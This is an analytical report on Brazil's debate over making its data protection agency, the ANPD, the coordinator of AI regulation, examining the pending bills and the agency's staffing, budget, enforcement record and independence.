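# The debate over Brazil's data protection agency (ANPD) as AI regulator: capacity, independence and suitability

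## What the ANPD is and what the AI bills would ask of it

The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD, from its Portuguese initials) is the Brazilian federal body that oversees the use of personal data. It enforces the 2018 general data protection law (Law 13.709), usually called the LGPD, which sets conditions for how companies and public bodies collect, keep and use information about people. The agency was called the National Data Protection Authority until September 2025, when its name and legal status changed. It also enforces the Digital ECA (Law 15.211), a 2025 law that protects children online.

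Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Congress is working on one, Bill 2338 of 2023, and the version the Senate passed in December 2024 would make the ANPD the coordinator of AI regulation. A year later the president sent Congress a second bill that would give the agency a similar but not identical role. Neither bill would have the ANPD regulate all AI in the country. Most of the dispute about the agency is over how much of the regulation it would handle itself and how much it would leave to others.

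### The system in the Senate's bill

Bill 2338 would create a national system of AI regulation and governance, the SIA. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur (the member who writes the text a committee votes on), set out the design in a supplementary report, *Complementação de voto*, in early December 2024. The committee made its last changes on 5 December. These mainly concerned online speech, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024). Their analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, was written for Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation that helped to draft the original bill and campaigned for its approval.

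Article 45 lists the members of the system, which the ANPD would coordinate. The other members would include the sector regulators, such as Anatel for telecommunications, Anvisa for health products and the Central Bank for banking. The regulators would cooperate through a standing council, the CRIA, which the ANPD would also coordinate. A committee of scientists and experts, the CECIA, would advise on technical matters. The federal executive would decide by decree which bodies belong to the system.

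The ANPD's main power as coordinator would be to write general rules. Under article 46, it would work with the other members to issue binding rules on what information operators must publish about their AI systems, how to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (a study of a system's effects on fundamental rights), and how to report serious incidents. The same article lets it issue general rules on AI for the whole country. Article 48 requires sector regulators to follow those general rules when they write specific ones. For example, the ANPD might set the steps of an impact assessment, and the Central Bank would work out how to apply them to a credit-scoring model.

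Some of the ANPD's other powers as coordinator are weaker. When a sector regulator runs a sandbox, a supervised trial of new products under relaxed rules, it must inform the ANPD, which may comment. Sector regulators approve codes of conduct in their own fields and notify the ANPD (article 40). Companies report serious incidents to the sector regulator, which judges how severe they are and may order a remedy (article 42).

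Supervision is shared more evenly. Article 49 would allow the ANPD to audit high-risk systems or order an audit, to ask public bodies about the AI they use, and to investigate suspected violations together with a sector regulator. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, support medical diagnoses or decide who receives welfare benefits. The ANPD would keep a public database of these systems (article 44). It would also approve codes of conduct for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many tasks, and decide with the rest of the SIA when developers of these models may follow simpler rules (article 33).

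The penalties in article 50 range from a warning to the suspension of a system. Fines can reach R$50 million per infringement or, for companies, 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil. Article 48 leaves each sector regulator its power to punish within its own field, so the Central Bank, rather than the ANPD, would ordinarily punish a bank that broke the AI law.

Article 47 makes the ANPD the residual regulator for activities that no sector regulator oversees, with full power to write rules, inspect and punish. A clothing chain's hiring tool would probably fall into this category, since no federal agency regulates clothes shops. The ANPD would most resemble an ordinary regulator in this role. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting article 47 and the matching clause of article 46, arguing that the two overlapped and concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes recorded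 their amendments as partly accepted, but only to explain that the clauses filled a gap, and both clauses stayed in the text.

The clearest account of how these roles should fit together is a legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil commissioned from the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma. Palma (2025), *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, describes the coordinator as a generalist that gives the system a common structure and only exceptionally addresses specific questions. The coordinator has no hierarchical authority over the other members, but its general rules bind them, and the line between general and specific rules is not obvious. If the ANPD prescribed the contents of an impact assessment in great detail, Anvisa could fairly complain that it had little left to decide about medical software. Article 46 provides for agreements between regulators on such matters.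 Palma also recommends a shared rule-making calendar, joint decisions and a procedure for settling conflicts.

### How the ANPD came to be named

The agency sought the role early. It published a preliminary analysis of the bill in July 2023 and a technical note that October. It later said this work laid the basis for a hybrid system, in which sector regulators keep their powers under a central coordinator. Gomes proposed such a system on 24 April 2024, but his draft left the executive to choose the coordinator.

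The ANPD responded in May with a set of proposed amendments. In *PL 2338* (2024), it called itself the most suitable body to lead, citing its duty to protect the constitutional right to data protection and its technical and regulatory expertise. Its proposed wording still let the executive designate the coordinator, but required it to do so within 180 days of the law's publication. The ANPD also asked for considerably more power than it eventually got. Only the coordinator would have imposed the law's penalties, after consulting the sector regulator in the more serious cases. Its powers over AI would have prevailed over the related powers of other public bodies, and it would have had final authority within the administration to interpret the law. The ANPD argued that a single interpreter would keep citizens' rights from varying between industries.

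The Senate's bill names the ANPD as coordinator, but its articles on the coordinator's duties include none of the three powers the agency had asked for. Gomes filed new versions on 7 and 18 June, 4 July and 28 November 2024, and by early December article 45 named the ANPD explicitly. Zanatta and Rielli date the move away from a single central authority to the middle of 2024 and link it to business opposition to concentrating power in a new state agency. The ANPD's description of the April draft suggests that the move had begun some weeks earlier.

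The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. It was a voice vote with no formal count, and three senators (Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão) declared their opposition, as reported in Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. Some later accounts, including a note by the law firm TozziniFreire, nonetheless call the vote unanimous. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's procedural record.

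### Why the executive sent its own bill

On 8 December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill, with Message 1.845, to create the SIA and designate the ANPD. A common explanation is that under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose bills that create federal executive bodies, and lawyers often read the rule to cover bills that give such bodies new duties. Bill 2338 came from a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, so a company facing a fine from the ANPD could argue that Congress had never validly given the agency its AI powers. A bill from the president would remove that argument.

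The explanation is plausible, but the government did not give it. Marques Junior (2025), who referred the bill to the Brazilian Bar Institute's AI committee for a legal opinion, reproduces its text and the ministers' explanatory note. The ministers mention the progress of Bill 2338 and write that the executive should itself propose how it will organise to meet the demands on it, but they cite no constitutional rule. Their wording is equally consistent with the constitutional motive and with the government simply wanting a different design.

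The bill itself contains some evidence for the second motive. The government could have cured a defect of authorship by copying the Senate's articles, but it changed them, as the comparison below shows.

| Matter | Bill 2338, Senate text | Executive's SIA bill |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the system | The ANPD (art. 45) | The CBIA, a council of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD (art. 1) |
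| General rules | Binding rules on listed subjects, made in collaboration with other members, and general rules on AI (art. 46) | Binding rules needed to carry out the law, after non-binding consultation of other members (art. 5) |
| Cooperation between regulators | Through the CRIA, which the ANPD coordinates (art. 45) | Under guidelines from the CBIA (art. 2); the CRIA becomes an advisory committee of civil society and business (art. 1) |
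| Audits of high-risk systems | The ANPD, without limit by sector (art. 49) | Sector regulators in their own fields, and the ANPD as residual regulator (art. 8) |
| Residual role | Economic activities with no sector regulator (art. 47) | Economic and social activities with no sector regulator (art. 6) |
| Penalties | A list, with a ceiling on fines (art. 50) | A power to punish, but no list (arts. 6 and 8) |

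The ANPD's one gain is that, as residual regulator, it would cover social as well as economic activities, which might bring in charities or community projects that the Senate's wording leaves in doubt. Its role as coordinator would shrink. It would no longer run the council where regulators meet, and it could no longer audit a high-risk system in a sector with its own regulator, although article 10 would still allow joint investigations. Article 8 also requires sector regulators to take into account the general rules of both the ANPD and the CBIA.

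The executive's bill could not work alone, because it contains no scale of penalties and few duties for companies. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) calls it complementary to Bill 2338, while Marques Junior says it alters Bill 2338's provisions. Both are correct, and the ANPD's exact powers will remain unclear until the Chamber reconciles the two texts.

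### Where the bills stand

The Chamber has not done so. Its president, Hugo Motta, agreed with the rapporteur there, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, that the report would be presented on 19 May 2026 and the full house would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. TozziniFreire attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. On 9 June Motta said the bill would advance only after dialogue with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This matters because a bill that the Chamber amends must return to the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reports that Ribeiro's report was still being prepared then. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento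 do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

On 1 October 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no sign of a report or a vote since then. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança* (2026) reports that Ribeiro attended events on AI governance in Brasília on 25 November. Until a report appears, the Chamber's position on the ANPD is unknown.

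Other bodies have already adopted their own AI rules. Anatel wrote eight AI principles into its general telecommunications rules in April 2025. In February 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution on medical AI that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment with the physician. If the delay continues, a coordinator will have to fit its general rules around more existing ones.

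### Capacity, independence and suitability

Objections to the ANPD's role are often raised together, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. The objection about capacity draws on the agency's staff, money and enforcement record to question whether it could write the general rules, audit the systems and police the residual area that the bills assign to it. The answer depends partly on the size of that residual area, which nobody has had to settle yet.

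Independence concerns who can steer the agency's decisions. Formal independence is the protection the law gives the agency, such as fixed terms for directors, while practical independence is how freely it acts when dealing with ministers and the companies it oversees. An agency can have strong legal protection and still be timid in its decisions.

Suitability is the question of whether an agency built around personal data should coordinate rules for AI systems that may not use any. Ample staff and complete freedom from political pressure would not settle it. Palma gives dam monitoring as one use of AI in a regulated field, and a faulty monitoring system could kill people without using anyone's personal data.

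In its own case for the role in May 2024, the ANPD cited both its constitutional mandate, which bears on suitability, and its technical expertise, which bears largely on capacity. Capacity, independence and suitability need to be assessed separately. A central bank, for example, could have both capacity and formal independence, with a large professional staff and directors on fixed terms. It would still be a poor choice to coordinate AI rules for hospitals and schools because its expertise lies in finance, and a bigger budget would not by itself make it suitable.

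## Does the ANPD have the staff, money and enforcement record?

Capacity here means enough people and money, technical skill in AI, and the ability to finish cases and rules. For the LGPD, Puchta (2026) similarly writes in *Além das multas* that the ANPD's strength depends on its administrative structure, its technical skill in information security and a public that knows its rights. The agency has grown quickly since 2025, but it has been much slower to turn that growth into finished cases and rules.

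### Staff

The ANPD started in 2020 with 36 appointed posts and no staff of its own, so it borrowed everyone from other public bodies. It had 50 civil servants in 2021 and 157 in 2025, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies by the agency's then president. The presentation gives a total of 218 people for September 2025, including contractors and interns.

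By October 2026 the ANPD had 412 staff. The figure appears in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), which cites the agency's sixth-anniversary report. The total included 188 seconded and 171 temporary staff, and most of the others came from careers that other parts of the government manage. The breakdown does not mention contractors or interns, so 412 is probably better compared with 157 than with 218.

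None of these people holds a permanent ANPD career post. The 2025 measure that turned the authority into an agency also created 200 posts for data protection specialists, but the first recruitment exam, in 2027, covers only 50 of them.

A regulator without career staff can lose its expertise because the people who acquire it have jobs to return to. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) reports staff turnover of 27.6% for the year, which met the agency's target of less than 35%. The agency's largest case took roughly three years. If people left at the 2025 rate every year, and evenly across teams, only about four in ten of those who began a three-year investigation would still be there at the end.

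The temporary staff should make the agency more stable for a while, since their contracts can last up to five years. But they arrived in 2026, so all will have to leave by about 2031. If Congress passed the AI law in 2027, many of the staff who wrote the first general rules could be gone before the first difficult cases under those rules ended.

Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, argue that the change of status expands the ANPD's capacity to enforce the law. The change does give the agency a legal way to hire permanent staff, but the benefit will come slowly because three-quarters of the new posts will stay empty even if the first exam fills every place on offer.

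### Budget

The ANPD's budget fell by 63% between 2022 and 2025, while its staff grew from 77 to 157 civil servants. Ortunho Junior gives the budget as R$38.1 million for 2022, R$23.9 million for 2024, R$14.0 million for 2025 and R$15.6 million for 2026.

The government's 2026 budget bill set aside R$205.1 million for Anatel's discretionary spending, about 13 times the R$15.5 million for the ANPD's. Discretionary spending covers things like rent, computer systems and outside contracts, but not the salaries of permanent staff. The ANPD's amount was the smallest among the 12 regulators in Ortunho Junior's comparison, and about half the next smallest, the water agency's.

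The ANPD's estimate of its own costs is better evidence of whether it is short of money than the gap with Anatel, an older agency with physical networks to inspect. The ANPD expected to need R$24.7 million in 2026 to keep operating at its existing size or R$39.0 million to expand as planned, and R$40.7 million in 2027. The R$15.6 million on offer would have covered 63% of the 2026 costs without expansion and 40% with it. The ANPD was asking for more money, so its estimates may be somewhat high.

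The shortfall may also have narrowed. The ANPD states in its annual report that its budget has since grown, but gives no amount. A larger budget will be of limited use, however, until the agency can spend it on time. In 2025 it completed about a third of its planned purchases, or 48% by value, against a target of 80%. It said some of the missing contracts were close to completion when the year ended.

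### How many cases it has finished

The most damaging figures for the ANPD concern its sanctioning proceedings. It opened 36 between November 2020 and October 2026 and concluded eight, according to Queiroz, who cites the anniversary document. At that rate, the 28 still pending would take another 21 years.

That calculation is misleading, mainly because most of the pending cases are new. *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Palhares, 2026) counts 24 sanctioning proceedings opened between January and the end of July 2026. Most of the 36 proceedings are also simple, since the agency opened 21 of them because organisations had not answered its requests about basic obligations. That leaves 15 proceedings in six years, of which the ANPD has probably finished eight. Six years is also too long a period to use, because the agency adopted its rules for calculating penalties only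 in February 2023.

The record before 2026 is still weak. The ANPD decided three cases in 2023, after an average of 474 days, and six in 2024, after an average of 609 days. It had set 288 days as its baseline. Part of the increase came from clearing old cases, which raises the average in the year they close. The agency decided no cases in 2025, although only one had carried over from the year before. More seriously, it opened only about a dozen cases in its first five years, under a law that covers almost every company and public body in Brazil.

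Published counts of these cases differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Date of count | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| TozziniFreire | Mid-2025 | 18 proceedings, 8 sanctions |
| Ortunho Junior | December 2025 | 6 sanctions applied, 5 cases under analysis |
| ANPD annual report | End of 2025 | 9 first-instance decisions since 2023 |
| Queiroz, from the anniversary report | October 2026 | 36 proceedings opened, 8 concluded |

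The figures of nine decisions and eight sanctions are compatible, because TozziniFreire's separate analysis of the agency's decisions found that nine bodies had faced charges, of which eight were sanctioned and one had its case closed. The anniversary report's figure of eight concluded cases is harder to explain, because a fine against TikTok in August 2026 should have brought the number of first-instance decisions to ten. The agency may be leaving out cases that are still open to appeal. The figure of 18 proceedings cannot be right if it uses the same definition as the total of 36, because adding the 24 from 2026 gives 42. By any of these counts, the ANPD had decided no more than about ten cases in six years.

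### From R$14,400 to R$153.7 million

By mid-2025 the agency had imposed a single fine, of R$14,400, on a private company. On 25 August 2026 it published a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The case concerned children's and teenagers' data. TikTok let people watch a feed without an account, and the ANPD (2026) found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing young people's data there or when registering them for accounts. The agency also found that ByteDance had not done enough to prevent either practice or to show that its safeguards worked. The penalties for the five violations averaged about R$31 million each, more than half of Bill 2338's ceiling per infringement, so the ANPD has already imposed penalties on the scale that the AI law would require.

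The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully, and accepted the company's compliance plan. Under the plan, accounts of users under 16 will start with the strictest privacy settings, and the feed that people can view without an account will have no ads in Brazil. The ANPD's technical notes on TikTok and children date back to 2023, so the process took about three years.

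ByteDance had ten working days from 24 August to appeal to the ANPD's board, but it is unclear whether the company did so. In November the agency was still checking whether ByteDance had carried out its orders, and Queiroz notes that the anniversary report does not make clear whether the company had paid the fine. The ANPD has shown that it can build a large case against a powerful company, but not yet that it can collect a large fine or defend one in court.

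Several other substantial cases are unresolved, and they will be a harder test for the ANPD's new staff than the 21 cases about unanswered letters. The agency is investigating whether the telephone company Claro shared too much customer data with the credit bureau Serasa. It is also looking into a security incident at a health institute that exposed the data of about 500,000 patients, and a flaw in the Sapphos app that affected around 14,000 users.

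### Correction before punishment

The ANPD argues that counting penalties misses most of its work. Under what it calls responsive enforcement, it monitors organisations, tells them what to correct, and turns to penalties when they refuse or keep breaking the rules. If a company fixes a problem after one letter, the public benefits sooner than it would from a two-year case.

The agency tested this approach on 56 companies and public bodies. It checked whether each had named a data protection officer, the person who answers for its use of personal data, and gave people a way to make requests. Twenty-seven complied fully, half of them private companies, according to TozziniFreire's *Progress on ANPD’s enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD* (2026). Another eight still had something to correct, and 21 did not reply. Google and iFood, a food delivery company, were among those with outstanding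 problems in June, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026).

The result gives the defence only modest support. The ANPD got 27 organisations to comply without a penalty, which would have taken years through sanctioning proceedings at its earlier pace. But the duties involved were among the easiest in the LGPD, and more than a third of the organisations ignored the regulator. The agency then opened proceedings against all 21 of them, as its approach requires. Queiroz points out that judging the method properly would require figures on how many organisations corrected their practices and whether they obeyed the agency's orders.

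Some company lawyers have the opposite complaint, that the ANPD has become too demanding and changes its requirements without notice. Palhares, a partner at the law firm BMA, describes a company that the agency charged with failing to publish its data protection officer's name. In earlier cases, the ANPD had written to the company first and closed the matter once the name appeared. This time it gave the company no chance to fix the problem. The name was on the company's website, but the agency objected that users needed too many clicks to find it, although no rule sets a maximum.

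Palhares also cites an inspection of a credit bureau that began with 27 questions. Some implied that companies should test whether ordinary users understand their privacy policies and keep statistics on how they handle requests, duties that neither the LGPD nor the agency's regulations spell out. Palhares advises companies, so the complaint is hardly neutral, and the LGPD does require clear information. But it is reasonable to want predictable requirements. The inspection also suggests that the ANPD is not idle, since it has staff who can write detailed questions and presumably review the answers. Companies would have less to complain about if the ANPD put its expectations into general rules, which it has struggled to finish.

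### Skill in AI

The ANPD has more experience with AI than its list of penalties suggests. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilian users' personal data to train AI, and at the end of August it let the company resume under a compliance plan. In January 2025 it barred Tools for Humanity, a company that scans irises to verify that someone is human, from paying people in Brazil for their scans. Both were preventive orders, which do not count as sanctions, as TozziniFreire explains. The agency can issue them before a sanctioning proceeding ends, so it can act quickly even when its formal cases are slow.

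These orders mainly concerned questions of data protection law, such as whether a payment undermines a person's consent, and did not require the agency to measure how an AI system performs. Its work on facial recognition comes closer to such measurement. It completed 27 inspection activities on the subject under its 2024–2025 priorities, and in its investigation of Paraná's state schools it criticised the lack of evidence that the system was secure or useful (Queiroz, 2026, *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*).

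The ANPD runs an AI sandbox with the United Nations Development Programme and the University of São Paulo, which it expects to improve its technical skills and supply evidence for future rules. In 2025 it selected three start-ups, Metatext, Synapse AI and Prevvine. The sandbox has won international recognition, including an award from the Future of Privacy Forum. However, because the pilot involves three small companies, the agency can learn little from it about supervising a large bank or the developer of a general-purpose model.

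In September 2026 the ANPD revealed that it was also setting up an AI centre through its innovation laboratory. Lucas Anjos, who heads the technology division, said the aim was to develop infrastructure and specialised staff (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). He said AI was already among the main concerns of the agency's inspection and regulation teams, whatever happened to the bills in Congress.

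The centre will have to compete with private companies for staff. When the ANPD opened its top security-incident post to outsiders in December 2026, the salary was about 50% below the market reference, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026). AI specialists are unlikely to be cheaper to hire. For now, the sandbox and the centre are better evidence of the agency's intentions than of its capacity.

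### Unfinished rules and the Digital ECA

The ANPD's main power as AI coordinator would be writing general rules, and its recent record on rules is poor. It finished no new rules in 2025, against a target of two. Of the 19 regulatory projects it had planned for 2025 and 2026, it had finished or closed two by October 2026, while 16 were in progress and one had not begun. It did better in 2024, when it issued regulations on security incidents, data protection officers and international data transfers.

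One unfinished project would explain how the LGPD applies to AI, especially article 20, which lets people ask for a review of automated decisions. The agency began work on it in May 2024 and asked the public for input that November. Its technical staff were still drafting the text at the end of June 2026, according to the ANPD's own progress report, *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026). In September 2026 the agency opened a consultation on its agenda for 2027 and 2028 that included AI among its themes (ANPD, 2026), so the project may well carry over.

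The ANPD has also not yet completed its regulation on data protection impact assessments, which was already on its agenda for 2023 and 2024. These assessments are the LGPD's closest equivalent to the algorithmic assessments in Bill 2338.

Extra analysts can produce drafts faster, but they would not remove every cause of delay, because only the board's directors can approve the drafts. In mid-2026, when the board had four of its five directors, finished drafts of guides on high-risk data processing, religious organisations and anonymisation were waiting for its approval.

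The Digital ECA has added to the ANPD's workload. The law sets duties for digital services on matters such as age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising, and the ANPD became responsible for it in September 2025. The agency began monitoring 37 companies that November, before the law took effect, and later extended its checks to app stores, operating systems and pornography sites. In December 2025, it added three projects on the law to its regulatory agenda.

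By the end of June 2026, all three of the ANPD's Digital ECA projects had a full draft and an analysis of their likely effects. The AI project, which began about a year and a half earlier, had neither. The agency can evidently produce drafts within months when a new law makes them urgent. But the Digital ECA also appears to have taken priority over AI, and an AI law would compete with it for the same directors and many of the same staff.

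Despite the agency's growth, it is unclear whether it can enforce both laws. The government authorised the 213 temporary posts in 2024, before the Digital ECA existed, to make up for the lack of permanent staff. The 200 specialist posts came alongside the new law, but the ANPD will not begin to fill them until after the 2027 exam. Until then, it must enforce the Digital ECA largely with seconded and temporary staff.

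## Is the ANPD independent of government and industry?

Almost half of the ANPD's staff are on loan from other public bodies, which gives some reason to doubt how freely the agency can act against the government. It must also resist pressure from the companies it oversees. Kira (2022), in *The Path Forward for the Brazilian National Data Protection Authority (ANPD)*, a University of Oxford policy brief, distinguishes political autonomy, which is freedom from political interference, from regulatory autonomy, which is the ability to resist pressure from companies. An agency can have one without the other, since a law that keeps ministers out of its cases does not stop an inspector from favoring a company they hope to work for.

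### From the Presidency to a regulatory agency

The ANPD has had three legal forms, each with more formal protection from the executive than the last.

| Period | Legal form | Decisions | Staff | Budget and assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until June 2022 | Body inside the Presidency | Executive authorisation needed for parts of its work | Borrowed from other bodies | Executive authorisation needed for spending |
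| June 2022 to September 2025 | Separate public entity | Technical and decision-making autonomy | Still borrowed | Own assets and budget, with proposals sent through the Justice Ministry |
| Since September 2025 | Regulatory agency | Same autonomy, plus in-house legal counsel and an audit office | 200 career posts, all still empty | Own assets, with budget proposals sent directly to the Planning Ministry |

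Both changes began as provisional measures, which take effect as soon as the president issues them but lapse unless Congress approves them. Congress made the first change permanent with Law 14.460 in October 2022 and the second (Provisional Measure 1.317) with Law 15.352 in 2026.

The 2022 change probably did more for the agency's independence, because it removed the need for the executive's permission. The 2025 change mainly simplified the budget process, according to *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Crespo, in *ANPD becomes independent regulatory agency*, gives the later change more weight, arguing that tenured specialists would free data protection from depending on the goodwill of whichever government is in power. That benefit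 won't come until the agency hires them.

The ANPD is formally linked to the Justice Ministry. Under Brazil's general law on regulatory agencies (Law 13.848 of 2019), this link does not put the agency under the minister's orders, so the minister cannot cancel a fine or tell inspectors to drop a case. The agency sends its annual report to the minister, Congress and the federal audit court, and the minister can propose new data protection policy.

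The government has more influence over the ANPD through its budget than through this link. That budget shrank sharply in the three years after the 2022 reform. An agency that needs more money has a reason not to annoy the ministries that draft the budget, though there is no sign that the government meant the cuts as punishment.

Kira identified funding as one of three gaps that the 2022 reform left open. President Jair Bolsonaro had vetoed the agency's power to charge fees, and Kira proposed that companies handling large amounts of data should pay for their own supervision. The European Commission can charge very large online platforms a similar fee of up to 0.05% of their annual worldwide net income. In late 2025, the ANPD was still asking for enough public money to cover its existing operations. A fee would make the agency less dependent on the government, but some of its income would then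 come from the companies it supervises. Relying on their money would matter less if the law fixed the rate, so that companies could not bargain over it.

The second gap was that cooperation with other regulators relied too heavily on personal ties between staff. Kira suggested making named officials in each agency responsible for this cooperation, and funding the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee to coordinate digital regulation. The AI bills would set up formal cooperation on AI, but this gap also remains open until one of them passes. The third gap, the risk that companies gain too much influence over the agency, has only partly closed.

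### What the European assessments found

The EDPB examined the ANPD because the European Commission was deciding whether Brazil protects personal data well enough for European companies to send it there without extra safeguards. To qualify, a country needs an independent authority that can act "without external influence". The EDPB welcomed the two changes in the ANPD's status and the new posts.

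The European Data Protection Board had one question about the ANPD's independence. It asked the European Commission to explain how far proposals from the National Council for Personal Data and Privacy Protection influence the agency's work. The council advises the ANPD by proposing strategic guidelines and recommending actions, and its members include representatives of the executive, Congress and the courts.

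The European Commission (2026) adopted an adequacy decision on Brazil's data protection regime in January. It found that an independent supervisory authority provides effective oversight, according to LexisNexis' *Commission adopts adequacy decision on Brazil’s data protection regime*. The lawyers Baladi, Lukic and Hubert (2026) write in *What Brazil's Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow* that Brazil's institutional framework played a critical role in the assessment.

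These findings are good evidence that the ANPD is formally independent, because the EU requires protection essentially equivalent to its own. They are weaker evidence of independence in practice, because the EDPB worked from the Commission's draft and public documents on official Brazilian websites, which are unlikely to record informal pressure such as a phone call from a minister.

### Who chooses the directors

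Brazil's president nominates the ANPD's five directors for fixed terms, and the Senate must approve them. Under the LGPD, directors can lose their posts early only if they resign, receive a final court conviction or are removed through disciplinary proceedings, so a president cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome decision. The first directors' terms ranged from two to six years so that their seats would not all become vacant at once.

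Bolsonaro appointed the first board in 2020. Three of its five members were military officers, including its president, Waldemar Ortunho, a reserve colonel. Queiroz recalls that the choice was controversial because the agency exists to protect fundamental rights. The agency must also police the state's use of personal data, which career officers might be reluctant to challenge.

Ortunho's six years in office show that the fixed term worked. He stayed through the change of government in 2023, and under his presidency the agency issued its order against Meta and fined ByteDance. But those cases involved foreign companies, so they are little evidence that he would confront the government that appointed him. In September 2026 he answered accusations of censorship by calling the ANPD a body of the state, as Motta (2026) reports in *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende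 cerco às redes*. In Brazil the phrase usually implies that an institution does not belong to the government of the day.

His term ended in November 2026, and Iagê Miola took over as interim president. The board had four directors in mid-2026, so unless someone has joined since, it now has three directors and two open seats. Any interim head who wants the permanent job needs a nomination from Brazil's president, which is a reason to fill the post quickly.

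President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election in October, but the Senate that takes office in February will have a right-wing majority. Veja's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026) reports that the government plans to speed up its nominations to regulatory agencies before then. *Governo quer preencher 33 vagas em órgãos regulatórios* (Couto, 2026) reports that Senator Randolfe Rodrigues said the government aimed to fill 33 vacancies in regulatory bodies by 17 December. It is unclear how many of the 33 are at the ANPD.

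Nominating directors while the Senate is friendly is lawful, and directors with fixed terms will not necessarily obey the president who nominated them. The previous president, Bolsonaro, also had a large influence on the regulators, since his appointees had held 23 of the 24 vacant agency seats. But rushing the nominations leaves senators less time to examine each candidate. Because Lula will have two consecutive terms, he will also be able to fill every seat at the federal agencies, which removes much of the benefit of staggered terms.

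The Senate is also considering a bill that would make it easier to appoint politicians as directors of federal regulatory agencies. Public officials and party leaders must now wait three years before becoming directors, and the bill would cut this to 30 days. *Senado adia votação de projeto que facilita nomeações políticas em agências reguladoras* (Abrão, 2026) reports that the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, offered three months as a compromise. The Senate moved the vote to 3 December but then cancelled that session, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Votação de projeto sobre agências reguladoras é adiado* (2026). The change could benefit senators who will be out of office from February.

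The opposition leader, Rogério Marinho, said the wait exists to prevent influence-peddling and the misuse of information. Senator Rogério Carvalho called it discriminatory because a banker can move to the Central Bank while the law treats someone from a party as an outcast. He has a point about the unequal treatment, but making bankers wait would fix it just as well as letting politicians in sooner. The bill covers federal regulatory agencies, so it would presumably apply to the ANPD's open seats.

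### Cases against public bodies

The ANPD's independence from the government is easiest to judge from its cases against the government. It has opened two sanctioning proceedings against the federal Ministry of Health, which showed that it was willing to charge a ministry. These are a harder test than a case against a state or a city, because the federal government nominates the agency's directors and drafts its budget.

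The ANPD has limited power to penalise a ministry. The LGPD does not allow one-off or daily fines against public bodies. The agency can issue a warning, publicise the violation, block or delete the data, or suspend the processing. Some of these penalties are severe, but suspending a health ministry's database could hurt patients more than officials. A mild penalty against a ministry is therefore weak evidence that the agency is timid, since it may have had no sensible way to be tougher.

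The agency has also pursued city and state governments. It is investigating the city of Feira de Santana for disclosing the personal information of more than 600 people with HIV or other health conditions. Queiroz reports that in Paraná it found five irregularities in the use of facial recognition in schools, including an inadequate legal basis, and concluded that the state's education department had obstructed its inspection. The agency was evidently prepared to confront a state government that resisted, but these cases are weaker evidence of its independence from the federal government, because states and cities have no part in choosing its directors.

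The ANPD has still not finished its rules on how public bodies may share personal data, even as the federal government connects more of its databases. The delay may reflect deference to the government, but general slowness is at least as likely an explanation, since most of the agency's other planned rules are also unfinished, including several that would bind companies.

Regulating AI would create more of these conflicts. The executive's SIA bill would have the ANPD monitor whether federal bodies meet minimum transparency standards for high-risk AI. The agency could also ask any public body about the data it used to train such systems, but under the same clause the ANPD could respond only with recommendations and technical notes.

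### Staff who come from companies or leave for them

The third gap Kira identified was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the companies it oversees over the wider public. Kira proposed more open rule-making as one remedy. The ANPD has made progress on this, holding 18 public consultations and 20 calls for evidence by October 2026. Consultations put companies' lobbying on the record, although large companies have the resources to send longer and better answers than most citizens can.

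Kira also wanted a cooling-off period designed for the ANPD's work. Federal officials had to wait six months before taking certain private jobs, a wait that may be too short to stop them from treating a future employer leniently. The general law for agencies sets the same wait for former directors, so the ANPD's change of status did not solve this problem.

On 27 November 2026 Miola signed an ordinance that lets people from outside the civil service head the security incidents unit from 8 December. Until then, only permanent civil servants could hold the post. The unit investigates data leaks and prepares cases that can end in penalties, so its head may see companies' confidential information, technical weaknesses and forensic reports. Queiroz warns that hiring from the private sector would make safeguards against conflicts of interest especially important.

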